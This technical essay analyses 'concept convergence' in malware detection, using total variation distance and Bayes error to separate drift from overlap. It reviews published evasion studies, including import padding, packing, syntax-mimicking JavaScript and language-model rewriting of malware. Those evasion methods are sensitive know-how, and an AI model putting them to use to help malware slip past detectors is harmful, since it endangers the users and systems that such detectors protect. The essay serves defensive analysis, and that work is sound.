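Bayes error = (1 − TV) / 2

The absolute value in the definition of TV does not affect this, because if B exceeds M by some amount in one region, M exceeds B by the same amount in the rest of the space. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory*, a set of notes that lays out such proofs for the proof checker Lean, gives the same result in another form, with TV equal to one minus the smallest possible sum of the two error rates.

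With a TV of 0, the best detector is no better than a coin toss. Small changes near the top of the scale also matter, since a fall in TV from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the Bayes error from 0.5% to 2.5%.

The formula changes when the classes differ in size. To minimise errors at a base rate of π, a detector should flag a vector x only if πM(x) exceeds (1 − π)B(x). If 1% of programs are malicious, x must be more than 99 times as common in malware as in goodware before flagging it reduces the number of errors. A detector that flags nothing has an error rate of 1%, so the Bayes error cannot exceed 1%, however far the classes converge. When malware is rare, the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is a better guide than the Bayes error.

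### The highest possible detection rate

For every region A, M(A) − B(A) is at most TV. If an operator fixes the false-positive rate B(A) at α, it follows that

detection rate ≤ α + TV

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses this inequality to put an upper bound on the success of privacy attacks. It also describes the inequality on a graph of the best detection rate against the false-positive rate. The line of slope 1 that just touches the curve from above meets the vertical axis at a height equal to TV.

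*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the same reasoning to distinguishing machine-written from human text, but its theorem holds for any two distributions. A detector that catches 90% of one class with a 1% false-positive rate needs a TV of at least 0.89, so even modest overlap rules out that performance. The paper also shows that AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. At a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

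By the same inequality, any detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate is a lower limit on TV. One good detector is therefore enough to rule out severe convergence on its features, provided it was tested on new samples that represent both classes. Poor detection is only weak evidence of convergence, because a better rule may exist.

These limits apply to programs judged one at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that several items from the same source are easier to classify than one. If δ is the TV for single items, the TV for batches of n independent items is at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2). With δ = 0.2, a batch of 150 items has a TV of at least 0.9. A package index could use this result when one account publishes many different packages, but extra copies of the same script would add no information.

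### Why convergence depends on the features

Let M* and B* be the distributions of whole programs, before the feature mapping φ turns them into vectors. Then

TV(M, B) ≤ TV(M*, B*)

To see why, take any region A of the feature space, and let A* be the set of programs whose vectors lie in A. Then M(A) = M*(A*) and B(A) = B*(A*), so any difference a detector can find between the feature distributions is also a difference between the program distributions. The reverse is not true, because φ gives some different programs the same vector. Some sets of programs therefore don't correspond to any region of the feature space, and the program distributions may differ most on one of those sets.

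Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* proves it for random transformations as well as fixed ones. The inequality also applies to every later step, such as hashing features into fewer slots or reducing the vector to a score, so no step can increase the distance between the classes.

A claim of convergence therefore means little unless it specifies the features. The crash reporter and the password thief described earlier have the same vector of counts, but a record of which file each one opened would distinguish them. If malware authors learn to match the counts of ordinary software, TV computed on the counts falls, but TV computed on a richer feature set may stay at 1.

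Combinations of features can also separate classes that single features do not. Guo and colleagues found that a decision tree from a detector called SAP caught 3.2% of packages that collected data without sending it anywhere, but 79.3% of packages that also sent it out. They explain that reading a machine's name is ambiguous by itself, while reading the name, packaging it and sending it to a server is strong evidence of malicious intent.

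Adding features to an existing set can never lower TV, because the best possible rule doesn't have to use them. A trained model may still get worse, because a learning algorithm with few examples and many features may not find that rule.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector uses a single feature, a score x. The score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with mean 0 for goodware and mean 2 for malware, and the two classes are the same size. The curves cross at x = 1, so the best rule flags every program with a score above 1. It wrongly flags 15.9% of the goodware and misses 15.9% of the malware, so its overall error rate is also 15.9%. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0.841 − 0.159, or about 0.68.

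If the malware drifts to N(−2, 1), the stale model flags only 0.1% of it and still flags 15.9% of goodware. Its error rate rises to 57.9%, which is worse than random guessing. The classes are still as far apart as before, so a fresh model that flags scores below −1 brings the error back to 15.9%.

Suppose instead that the malware converges on goodware, moving to N(0.5, 1). The stale model catches 30.9% of it and has an error rate of 42.5%. A fresh model lowers the threshold to 0.25, where the new curves cross, but its error rate is still 40.1%.

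| | Malware scores | TV | Error of stale model | Error of fresh model | Best detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | N(2, 1) | 0.68 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 37% |
| After drift | N(−2, 1) | 0.68 | 57.9% | 15.9% | 37% |
| After convergence | N(0.5, 1) | 0.20 | 42.5% | 40.1% | 3% |

Drift lowers the accuracy of the stale model, trained on older data, more than convergence does, but the size of the drop is not enough to identify its cause. Only the error of the fresh model, trained on recent data, can distinguish drift from convergence.

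The convergence case also includes a little drift. The stale model's error rises by 26.6 percentage points. About 24 of those points come from the higher Bayes error, which retraining cannot remove, and the rest come from an outdated threshold. Real changes in malware probably often combine convergence and drift too.

With a false-positive limit of 1%, retraining after convergence does not improve detection. The limit requires a threshold of about 2.33, which depends only on the goodware distribution, and that has not changed. The old and retrained models therefore use the same threshold and catch the same 3% of malware. The upper bound on detection, α + TV, is 21%. Before convergence it was 69%, while the best detector caught 37%. In this example, detection reaches the bound only at a threshold where the two curves cross. At strict false-positive limits, detection can collapse while the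 bound is still much higher.

### Has it happened to real malware?

Guo and colleagues collected 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 benign packages from npm, and ran existing detectors on them without changing the detectors' settings. One detector, SAP, used a decision tree to catch 87.15% of the malicious packages published in 2021 but only 39.49% of those published in 2023. Malware had meanwhile become simpler. The average number of calls to sensitive functions fell from 12.52 per package in 2021 to 6.82 in 2023, and obfuscation became less common between 2022 and 2023. Guo and colleagues conclude that this simpler malware had merged with benign packages in SAP's feature space.

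The explanation is plausible, but their test can't establish it. A stale model catches less malware under either drift or convergence, and they neither trained a new model on packages from 2023 nor measured the distance between the classes. SAP's tree was trained on 102 samples. Guo and colleagues report that it flagged only packages that closely matched those samples, so it might have missed any new style of malware, whether or not the style resembled goodware. The benign set also contains only the latest version of each package, so they can't follow M and B together from year to year.

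Some of the study's results suggest that SAP's 140 features still separate the classes fairly well. A version of SAP with a different learning algorithm, XGBoost, caught 83.5% of the malware in the collection, and its precision implies a false-positive rate of about 4.3%. By the reverse inequality, TV on those features is at least 0.79 for the whole collection. That figure pools all years, so the separation in 2023 alone may have been much worse. SAP's tree also partly recovered in 2024 and 2025, when more malware began to abuse install scripts, which SAP measures. The study recommends retraining learned detectors every quarter or replacing them with tools that monitor behaviour. Quarterly retraining would make sense against drift but would do little against convergence.

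Guo and colleagues attribute the decline of another detector, Cerebro, to something closer to ordinary drift, in which attack code moved away from the examples the detector had learned. Cerebro caught 76.61% of the malware from 2022 but 27.04% of the malware from 2024 and 2025. Both explanations could be correct, even for the same packages, because the two detectors use different features.

They also report that the version of the tool Packj that looks for sensitive functions in code caught more than 97% of malware in every period. They take this as evidence that detectors based on what code does stay effective longer than those based on how it looks. But Packj also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 benign packages, or about 86%. Its detection rate exceeds its false-positive rate by only 13 percentage points, so its steadiness over time is weak evidence that the classes remained distinct.

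### Can a detector fail without distribution shift?

Convergence can't happen without a shift in the data, although Guo and colleagues' contrast between convergence and drift may suggest that it can. A fixed detector flags a fixed region A, so its detection rate M(A) can't fall unless the malware distribution M changes. P(y|x) changes as well. In the worked example, the chance that a program with a score of 2 is malicious falls from 88% to 71% after convergence.

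The overall mix of programs, however, may hardly change. Write M₀ for the old malware distribution and M₁ for the new one, and assume that B and π stay the same. The mix goes from πM₀ + (1 − π)B to πM₁ + (1 − π)B. The benign terms cancel, so the distance between the old mix and the new one is

π × TV(M₀, M₁)

If only the malware changes, the frequency of any feature pattern among all releases can change by at most π, the share of releases that are malicious. In the PyPI data that Montaruli and colleagues collected, π was about 0.24%, so even if all the malware changed beyond recognition, no pattern's frequency would change by more than about 0.24 percentage points. An operator who monitored only the whole stream might well conclude that nothing had shifted.

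The same limit applies to drift, so a stable mix is not a sign of convergence. With a base rate of 1%, the drift in the worked example changes the mix by 0.95 percentage points, and the convergence changes it by 0.55 points.

The two cases differ more clearly in the scores of individual programs. Suppose a conformal evaluator, a drift detector of the kind Barbero and colleagues study, rates each program that the stale model classifies as benign by its distance from the average benign score, 0. Only 4.6% of goodware is at least as far from 0 as a drifted malicious program with a score of −2, so that program has a p-value of 0.046 and the evaluator would reject it at a threshold of 0.05. A converged program with a score of 0.5 has a p-value of 0.62 and passes. Some drifted malware will also pass if the evaluator measures the wrong kind of distance. But malware whose features have merged with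 those of most goodware has nothing unusual in those features for the evaluator to detect.

### Is convergence a kind of drift?

Concept convergence is a form of concept drift under the most common definition of drift. Barbero and colleagues illustrate drift with a malware family that looks just like benign apps, which is an extreme case of convergence. They add that a model will misclassify the family even if neither P(x) nor P(y) has changed. P(x) would stay exactly the same only if goodware shifted to offset the new malware, but when malware is rare, P(x) barely changes anyway. Alam and colleagues define drift as a change in P(y|x), which also includes convergence.

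But Barbero and colleagues' general description of drift, in which malware becomes less and less like the original training examples, fits convergence less well. Converged malware has become less like the malicious training examples and more like the benign ones. A method that looks for unfamiliar programs is suited to drift in the general sense but may miss convergence, which is their own example of drift.

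*Covariate Shift in Malware Classification*, published in Towards Data Science, gives a different reason to distinguish the concepts. It argues, without claiming a proof, that a sufficiently complete representation of a file determines whether the file is malicious, and that probabilities between 0 and 1 arise mainly when the model's input omits relevant parts of the file. On this view, convergence is a loss of information in the measurements. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the feature map φ may discard information that would separate the classes.

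Botacin (2025), in *Malware Detection under Concept Drift*, separates a class's "concept", meaning what its members look like, from the frontier that a classifier draws between classes. A change in malware can cause misclassification only if it moves programs towards the frontier. Errors begin once programs cross it, and Botacin recommends retraining early when malware changes in this direction.

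The direction of change is useful as a warning but doesn't distinguish drift from convergence. In the worked example, malware moves towards the old frontier in both cases. Under drift, it crosses the frontier, passes through the range of ordinary goodware and ends up on the far side, where a newly trained model can catch it. If the classes converge, it stops among the goodware. Distinguishing the two requires comparing malware with current goodware. Botacin's categories instead compare each class with an existing classifier's frontier and with what that classifier has learned about the class.

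The disagreement is largely about definitions. If concept drift means any change in P(y|x), convergence is one form of it. If drift means only a change that a newly trained model could learn, the two are different, although both can happen at once. The narrower definition is more useful to an operator deciding whether to pay for new labels. Guo and colleagues also need it to contrast convergence with drift. They reject the drift explanation because malware became simpler rather than more sophisticated, but simpler malware can drift as easily as complicated malware.

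### Hard cases

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a particular model misclassifies it. Suppose a model treats some region of the feature space as benign because its training data contained almost no programs there. Only one benign program in 100,000 falls in the region, but malware authors alter their programs until 20% of malware does. The stale model misses all of it. A fresh model could flag the whole region and catch that 20%, with only one extra false alarm per 100,000 benign programs. The classes still differ greatly there, so the failure is a model error, not convergence. If malware authors had instead moved their programs into a region that also held 20% of goodware, a fresh model could have caught them only by flagging that goodware too. Convergence is defined over whole populations, so one altered program can defeat a detector while leaving M practically unchanged.

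A low detection rate alone doesn't show whether the model made an error or malicious and benign packages really overlap. In Guo and colleagues' collection, some packages wrap their code in a program that modifies itself and won't run if it has been tampered with. SAP's tree and Cerebro each caught about 5% of the packages with such defences against analysis. Presumably few benign packages contain anything similar, which points to model error. But if a detector's features don't capture the wrapper, these packages may resemble benign ones on those features, and there the overlap would be real.

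Remote-administration tools are difficult for a different reason. Their label depends on the owner's consent, as with the administrator's scripts mentioned earlier, so the same file can belong to both classes. Even the distance between whole programs, TV(M*, B*), is then less than 1, and by the data-processing inequality no feature of the file can raise it. The permissions that Barbero and colleagues discuss are an easier case. Access to a phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app, and a detector can at least try to identify the kind of app.

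TV can also understate the problem with such tools. Suppose one tool makes up 30% of malicious files and 1% of benign ones, and the classes are otherwise completely separate. TV is then 0.99, which suggests almost no overlap. But if 1% of all files are malicious, 10,000 files will include 30 malicious copies of the tool and 99 benign ones, so a given copy has only a 23% chance of being malicious. The tool counts as a case of convergence only if the overlap has grown, for instance because intruders have switched from writing their own software to using the commercial product. Common datasets may hide this change entirely. Joyce and colleagues, for example, label files by antivirus votes, so every copy of a file gets the same label no matter who installed it.

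Malware can also become more varied without becoming more like benign code. A thousand new families might each have their own sequence of function calls that never occurs in goodware. If the detector's features record these sequences, TV is 1, because a rule that lists all thousand would catch every malicious program and no benign one. A model trained on samples from 600 of the families might still miss most of the other 400. These errors would come from a shortage of examples, so more labelled malware would reduce them.

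The npm packages seem to have changed in the opposite way. In 2021, 5.1% of the malicious packages made only one or two calls to sensitive functions. In 2024 and 2025, 12.6% did, and about half of those only ran a single shell command. Legitimate build scripts also run shell commands, so a detector that records only whether such a call is present has little basis for telling the two apart, even though this malware is less varied than the malware it replaced.

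## How changes to code bring the two classes together

Changes to malicious code bring the two classes together only when the altered programs share their features with much benign software. Otherwise, a detector's failure is a model error that training a new model could correct. Most evasion experiments test only a fixed detector, which fails in both cases. Few also train a new model or compare the altered malware with current benign software.

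### Benign content added to malicious files

A malware author can add material to a file without removing anything or changing how the program behaves. Any feature that counts bytes or strings across the whole file will then include the additions. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier attacks of this kind on Windows detectors. Kolosnjaji and colleagues added bytes to the end of malicious files in 2018, and Demetrio and colleagues later inserted content from benign programs into unused parts of the file. Hu and Tan's MalGAN altered feature vectors instead of files, and Dautartas and colleagues point out that nobody had demonstrated how to make the same changes to real programs.

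One study examined the functions imported by 678 malicious Windows programs and 3,121 benign ones in five categories, such as office tools and administration tools. Each file became a vector of 2,713 zeros and ones, one for each function it might import. The detector combined the votes of two random forests and two logistic regressions and caught 87.5% of the malware.

A neural network then chose imports to add to each malicious file to make it pass for the benign category it already resembled most. For comparison, the researchers also tried adding either that category's most common imports or random imports. The table gives the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

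| Imports added | Chosen for each file | Most common in the benign category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for 20 chosen imports. Dautartas and colleagues also tested commercial products by adding 50 imports to each of ten real malicious files and submitting them to VirusTotal. The average number of products raising an alarm fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71.

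Random additions had almost no effect, so the detector must have treated particular imports as evidence that a file was harmless. Whether a better detector could avoid this mistake depends on the malware's original imports. Suppose a malicious file imports one function that records keystrokes and another that alters other programs' memory, and no benign file imports both. However many imports the author adds, the vector still includes that pair, so it can't match any benign file's vector, and a rule that flags the pair would still work. Additions can produce an exact match only if some benign program has all of the malware's original imports.

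That is easier for a program with few imports, and some of the malicious files had only five. The number of imports does not separate the classes either, since the malware averaged 111, more than office tools (69) but fewer than security tools (125) and administration tools (149).

Dautartas and colleagues also plotted the altered malware and found most of it among the benign clusters. The plot uses 128 numbers that part of the detector computes from the imports. By the data-processing inequality, two classes may overlap in those numbers and still be far apart in the full list of 2,713 imports. The plot therefore explains why this detector failed, but it doesn't show that every detector based on imports would fail. The researchers recommend retraining the detector on altered files as a defence, but they did not do this themselves.

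Malware authors outside the laboratory also pad their code. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that Russia-linked groups filled with AI-generated decoy code. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving time setting in 32 places, apparently to look harmless to an analyst. Hardly any legitimate script would do that, so a detector that counts function calls could use the padding to identify the malware. CANFAIL has comments describing blocks of its code as unused filler.

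Real overlap is more likely when a malicious program also works as a benign one. According to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), which summarises a report by the security company Acronis, the applications in the TamperedChef campaign edited PDFs and opened manuals as advertised. They also carried valid code-signing certificates, which the operators obtained through shell companies and replaced whenever an issuer revoked one. A feature that records whether a file has a valid signature has the same value for these programs as for signed goodware, and so do features that describe the PDF editor. Only features that capture the hidden part of the program, or its origin, could separate the classes.

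### Packing and obfuscation

Packing hides a program's original features, but padding leaves them in place. Legitimate developers also pack software, so how much malicious and benign programs overlap depends on both classes.

Consider an extreme case in which packing removes every difference between malware and goodware. Packed files then have the same distribution of features in both classes. Let m be the share of malware that is packed and b the share of goodware that is packed. If packed files never look like unpacked ones, and unpacked malware never looks like unpacked goodware, then

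TV(M, B) = 1 − min(m, b)

The two distributions overlap only on packed files, and the overlap equals the smaller of the two packed shares. If 60% of malware and 5% of goodware is packed, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.95. A detector that flags every packed file catches all the malware but wrongly flags 5% of goodware, while one that lets every packed file through avoids false alarms but misses 60% of the malware.

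If legitimate developers started to pack 30% of their software and malware stayed the same, TV would fall to 0.70, and a detector that flagged every packed file would have a false-positive rate of 30%. If instead the packed share of malware rose from 60% to 90% and the share for goodware stayed at 5%, TV would remain at 0.95, but a detector that lets packed files through would miss far more malware.

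Real packers usually leave some trace of the original, as the study by Aghakhani and colleagues suggests, so TV is higher than this formula would give. A detector that fails on an unfamiliar packer may recover once developers train it on files from that packer, but more examples won't help it distinguish files whose differences the packer has erased from the features.

Obfuscation of scripts raises the same problem. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, notes that criminals often use an off-the-shelf JavaScript obfuscator whose npm package has more than 180,000 downloads a week. It says the tool's output is easy to fingerprint because the tool changes code in predictable ways. But the fingerprint only shows that the tool was used, and some of those downloads presumably come from developers protecting their code from copying. Obfuscation makes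 malware look less like ordinary goodware but more like goodware that has also been obfuscated, so a detector can safely flag the fingerprint only where few legitimate scripts have it.

### Malicious scripts with benign syntax

HideNoSeek, which Fass, Backes and Stock presented in 2019, is probably the clearest laboratory example of convergence. It produced malicious JavaScript whose syntax trees were identical to those of scripts on popular, benign websites. A detector that uses only the tree's structure, and not the functions the script calls or the values it passes, can't tell the malicious script from the benign one.

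An ordinary classifier missed more than 99.9% of these disguised malicious scripts. The researchers then trained a new classifier on examples of them, but it wrongly flagged more than 88% of benign scripts. Even if it caught every disguised script, its detection rate would exceed its false-positive rate by less than 12 percentage points.

This result applies only to detectors that rely on syntax. The disguised scripts still called different functions and handled different data from the benign ones, so a detector that recorded names, values or behaviour might separate the classes. The researchers built the scripts for the test, so the results can't be used to estimate how much real malware has this form.

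### Rewriting by language models

A language model can also rewrite malicious code without copying any particular benign program. Unit 42 used one to rewrite a few hundred malicious JavaScript samples and discarded any version whose behaviour had changed. The rewriting changed a deep learning detector's verdict from malicious to benign 88% of the time. For one phishing script, changes to its layout, text strings and variable names lowered the score from nearly 1 to below 0.01. Thirteen products on VirusTotal had flagged the original script, but none flagged the new version, even four days later.

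These changes affect how the code looks, so the detector had probably learned the appearance of its training examples instead of what made them malicious, which suggests a model error. But legitimate web developers also remove spaces and shorten variable names to make pages load faster. If a detector's features record little besides layout and naming, the rewritten scripts may well overlap with goodware on those features.

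Unit 42 argues that code from a language model looks more natural than code from an obfuscation tool. In its measurements, the randomness of the text in the model's versions was much closer to that of the originals than in the tool's versions. This shows that the model's rewriting left one feature, randomness, nearly unchanged. The measurements compare the rewritten malware only with the original malware, so they can't show that it became more like benign scripts.

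The researchers also generated 10,000 rewritten versions of phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, added them to the training data, and retrained their detector. The new model's detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later was 10% higher. Some of the old model's errors were therefore avoidable without changing the kind of input, which fits drift or overfitting better than complete overlap between the two classes.

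The size of the improvement is hard to interpret, though, because Unit 42 does not say whether 10% means percentage points or a relative increase, and gives no false-positive rate. The new model could catch more malware by flagging more scripts of every kind, without separating the classes any better. The test also used malware from real attacks rather than the rewritten scripts, so its result cannot be compared with the 88%.

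*LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to compiled programs. A language model rewrote functions in the source code of ten Windows malware programs, and a researcher fixed any compilation errors. This produced 618 variants, each of which took about 80 seconds of manual work on average. Of these, 449 (73%) triggered alarms from fewer antivirus products on VirusTotal than the original program did.

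The effect varied by program. For the simplest one, Exeinfector, the average share of products that flagged it fell from 72% to 41%. For several others the share fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and for Predator and Conti it barely changed. Rewriting could also make a program easier to detect. When the model obfuscated Exeinfector's code, the detection rate on another scanning service, Hybrid Analysis, rose to 41%. Akil and colleagues think the model may have added a well-known check for debugging tools, which is a common sign of malware.

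Their evidence on learned detectors is much more limited. They tested three, each with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Two flagged none of the ten original programs, so they could not be used to measure evasion. The third, Malgraph, flagged four. They applied six kinds of rewriting to each of those four programs, giving 24 combinations. In the most successful combination, 91% of the variants evaded Malgraph, but in 15 combinations none did.

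Some variants may have looked less malicious because they no longer worked. Akil and colleagues compared the system functions each variant called with those the original called, and counted a variant's behaviour as intact if at least 96% of the original sequence remained in the same order. Among variants with lower detection on VirusTotal, the share that passed this check ranged from about 20% for Conti to 86% for RedPetya. A variant that has lost its ability to encrypt or steal files may no longer belong in M. If researchers leave it there, the two classes will seem closer than they are.

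Akil and colleagues suggest that evasion succeeded because the model added new libraries and reorganised the code, which changed the compiled file. They did not measure how close the changed files were to benign software. The files may differ from both known malware and benign software, in which case a newly trained classifier could learn to recognise them.

### Variety without similarity

Language models can write the same program in many ways, which makes the program harder to detect by searching for copies of known code. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, measured how much these versions vary. They had a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, produce 200 working versions of a program that finds files, encrypts them and sends them to a server. For half of the versions, they asked the model to avoid its earlier solutions.

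The distance between two versions is the number of edits needed to turn one syntax tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree, so identical trees have a distance of 0. The encryption code varied the most, with an average distance of 0.38 without the request for variety and 0.43 with it. The code that joined the parts together was nearly the same every time without the request (0.085) but varied widely with it (0.38).

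When the researchers asked for variety, a clustering algorithm left at least 88% of the versions ungrouped for three of the program's four parts. But a simple text signature worked. For two of the parts, one short sequence of code appeared in all 100 versions from each half of the experiment. The other two parts needed at most three sequences to cover every version.

A rule based on such a signature flags all of this malware. If the sequence is also rare in goodware, the TV between M and B is close to 1, however much the rest of the code varies. Hortea and colleagues excluded sequences made entirely of the programming language's standard vocabulary, but they did not search benign programs for the remaining sequences, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

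The signatures may also have worked because of how the experiment was designed. Every version had to use the same file names and function names so that its parts would fit together, and the shared sequences came from those names. Hortea and colleagues warn that a program written in one piece would not have these fixed connections. Its versions might be harder to cover with a few signatures, but that would not make them resemble goodware.

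They also used a neural network that represents code as vectors, with similar code close together. For three of the four parts, the deliberately varied versions formed a single group. The researchers see this as a problem for analysts who need to tell variants apart. A detector that only has to separate malware from goodware could benefit, because one region would contain every version. But the detector would fail if ordinary file-transfer or encryption code fell in the same region, and the study did not test whether it does.

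A large distance between versions can be a sign of poor code. A language model much smaller than the commercial one produced working file-search code in only 126 of 2,480 attempts, but its versions were further apart on average (0.45) than the commercial model's. Hortea and colleagues attribute this to errors such as invented functions and stray text.

*Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment at University College Cork. An AI coding assistant wrote a shell script that archives a folder and sends it to a server, then wrote six more versions of it. After each version, the assistant also wrote rules to detect it, and the next version evaded all the rules written up to that point. The rules matched fixed pieces of text, and the researchers acknowledge that a person would probably have written broader ones.

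When they ran, all seven versions read the folder, started an archiving program and opened a network connection. Roedig and colleagues conclude that monitoring behaviour is more reliable than matching text. But behaviour that stays the same across malware may also be common in goodware. A nightly backup script, for example, would do all three things. The monitoring rules could avoid this ambiguity because the researchers had specified the secret folder and the server's address in advance. The experiment shows how quickly fixed rules can become outdated, but it included no benign scripts and no learned classifier, so it can't establish whether the classes overlap.

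### Changes in benign software

Dautartas and colleagues expect goodware to have fairly stable features, because its developers have no reason to evade detection. Developers may still change their code in ways that make it resemble malware, for example by packing it. AI coding tools could have a similar effect, since legitimate programmers and malware authors can use the same ones.

In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, describes what makes her suspect that AI wrote a malicious script. The script may have a comment on every function, all in the same format and sometimes with emojis, and log messages in consistent, grammatical English. She notes that such comments are good practice in ordinary software but unusual in malware.

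If a detector has learned to associate tidy comments with goodware, AI-written malware will look more like goodware on that feature. A detector that has instead learned to treat emojis in comments as a sign of malware would become less accurate as ordinary developers adopted the same AI tools. If emojis appear in the comments of 40% of malicious scripts and 2% of benign ones, a detector that uses only this feature has a TV of 0.38. TV falls to 0 if emojis become equally common in benign scripts, even though the malware has not changed.

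The two classes would still differ in behavior. An AI assistant may write comments in the same style for a password stealer and a calendar app, but the two programs read different files and contact different servers. Convergence in style therefore matters most for detectors that rely on it. It matters less for compiled programs, because compilation removes comments, though log messages can survive.

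Some of the similarity between the classes long predates AI. Kaye still finds malware that contains sample code from the internet, including placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass". Anyone writing a legitimate program can copy the same sample. Legitimate remote-access tools also create overlap, because intruders use them too. Help Net Security reports that Acronis examined more than 1.8 million computers that already ran its own remote-management software and found at least one other remote-management or remote-access tool on 63.1% of them. These computers are not typical, since their owners had already chosen such software. The figure suggests that benign use is common, but it covers a single period, so it doesn't show that use has grown.

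To measure whether goodware is becoming more like malware, researchers would need dated goodware samples and a consistent way to record packing, obfuscation or AI-written style in them. None of these studies followed goodware over time this way.

### AI-written malware outside the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers alter every malicious program in a test set, but in practice only some malware authors will adopt a given technique. If a share s of malware changes and the rest stays the same, the probability of any region under M can change by at most s. TV can therefore fall by at most s, and so can the detection rate of a fixed detector. For example, if malware authors used a disguise for 5% of malware, TV would fall by no more than 0.05, even if the disguise made that malware identical to goodware.

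The share of malware that uses AI-written disguises is unknown, but there is some evidence on how much AI-related malware reaches real victims. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Only 12 appeared on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR, though the company's firewalls also forwarded a small number for analysis. Unit 42 concludes that most such malware is demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions that have never reached a production environment.

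The figure of 12 out of 405 is neither the share of malware written by AI nor a success rate. The collection includes programs that only imitated an AI brand, as well as programs that contain AI-written code or consult a language model while they run. Many of the samples were never meant to attack anyone, so their absence from customers' computers is weak evidence of how well real attacks work. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, nevertheless takes the result as evidence that AI has not made malware more successful. Unit 42 could also count only malware that it recognised as AI-related and that reached its own customers.

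Some real attackers appear to use AI-written code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks* reports Unit 42's assessment that the attackers behind Shai-Hulud, a campaign that spread through npm packages, used a language model to generate malicious scripts. Google's researchers reached a similar conclusion about a criminal group's script for exploiting a web administration tool. According to Help Net Security, the script had textbook formatting, explanatory notes and an invented severity score for the flaw.

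Claims about the overall volume of AI-written malware are weaker. Express Computer's *AI is reshaping how cybercriminals attack* reports that the security company Elastic found a 15.5% rise in "generic threats" in a year. Elastic says these are typically malware loaders built with AI. The rise alone is not evidence of who or what wrote them, and the figure doesn't measure whether the loaders look like goodware.

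In ITPro's *‘They are able to move fast now’*, Deepen Desai of the security company Zscaler says that his team identifies AI-written malware by the comments that AI coding tools typically leave. Given Kaye's observation about compilation, this method works only on scripts and other code that reaches the analyst with its comments intact. Malware authors can also delete the comments, so the malware that analysts recognise as AI-written probably comes disproportionately from careless authors. Kaye says that in her current job she has not, as far as she knows, taken apart any malware written entirely by AI.

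This selection makes it hard to judge how far AI has brought the classes together. A script with obvious marks may be easy to separate from goodware if few legitimate scripts share them, while a script with no marks may never be counted. Kaye's experience with advertising fraud is some evidence that AI-assisted production can leave other traces. Campaigns that used to involve tens of apps now involve hundreds, but the apps look mass-produced or share technical features. A detector could use those features as long as legitimate apps did not share them.

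## Measuring overlap and telling it from drift

Studies of ageing detectors usually plot a single fixed model's accuracy month by month, but drift and convergence can produce the same falling curve.

### Why one accuracy curve is not enough

A fall in an old detector's detection rate isn't enough to tell drift from overlap. Suppose a detector flags every program that contains a certain string, which occurs in 80% of malware and in no goodware. A year later, only 30% of malware contains the string, so the detection rate has fallen to 30%. If the malware that lost the string has gained a new one that no goodware contains, a new model could learn both strings and catch 80% again. If that malware has instead become identical to ordinary goodware in every feature, a new model would still catch only 30% unless it also flagged goodware.

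Accuracy also varies with the proportion of malware, as in Sabbah and colleagues' tests, so comparisons between dates must hold that proportion constant. The error rates below assume equal numbers of malicious and benign programs.

### Splitting the rise in error

Three error rates are enough to separate the two causes. The fresh error at the start is the error of a model trained and tested on programs from the first period. The stale error now is the same model's error on current programs. The fresh error now is the error of a new model, trained on current programs with the same features and tested on other current programs. Then

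rise in error = (stale error now − fresh error now) + (fresh error now − fresh error at the start)

The first bracket is the part due to drift, which a new model would remove, and the second is the part due to overlap, which would remain. The split for the two cases in the worked example is as follows.

| | Fresh error at the start | Stale error now | Fresh error now | Due to drift | Due to overlap |
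|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After drift | 15.9% | 57.9% | 15.9% | 42.0 points | 0 |
| After convergence | 15.9% | 42.5% | 40.1% | 2.4 points | 24.2 points |

This split is a diagnostic built from standard quantities, but it is not an established test. It works perfectly in the example because both fresh models use the best possible rule. A real model's error is the Bayes error plus an excess caused by too few examples or an unsuitable algorithm. The second bracket therefore includes any change in that excess as well as the change in the Bayes error.

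Researchers can limit this problem by using the same algorithm, number of training samples and amount of tuning at both dates, but they can't remove it, because malware that has become more varied takes more examples to learn. They can check for a shortage of examples by training the fresh model on a quarter, then half, then all of the current data. If its error is still falling as the data grow, part of the apparent overlap comes from having too few examples. If several unrelated algorithms level off at about the same error, real overlap becomes more likely.

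The fresh model may do worse than the stale one, for instance if the old training set was ten times larger. The drift part is then negative. Because the stale model uses the same features, its error is also an upper bound on the current Bayes error, so the lower of the two errors is the better estimate of it.

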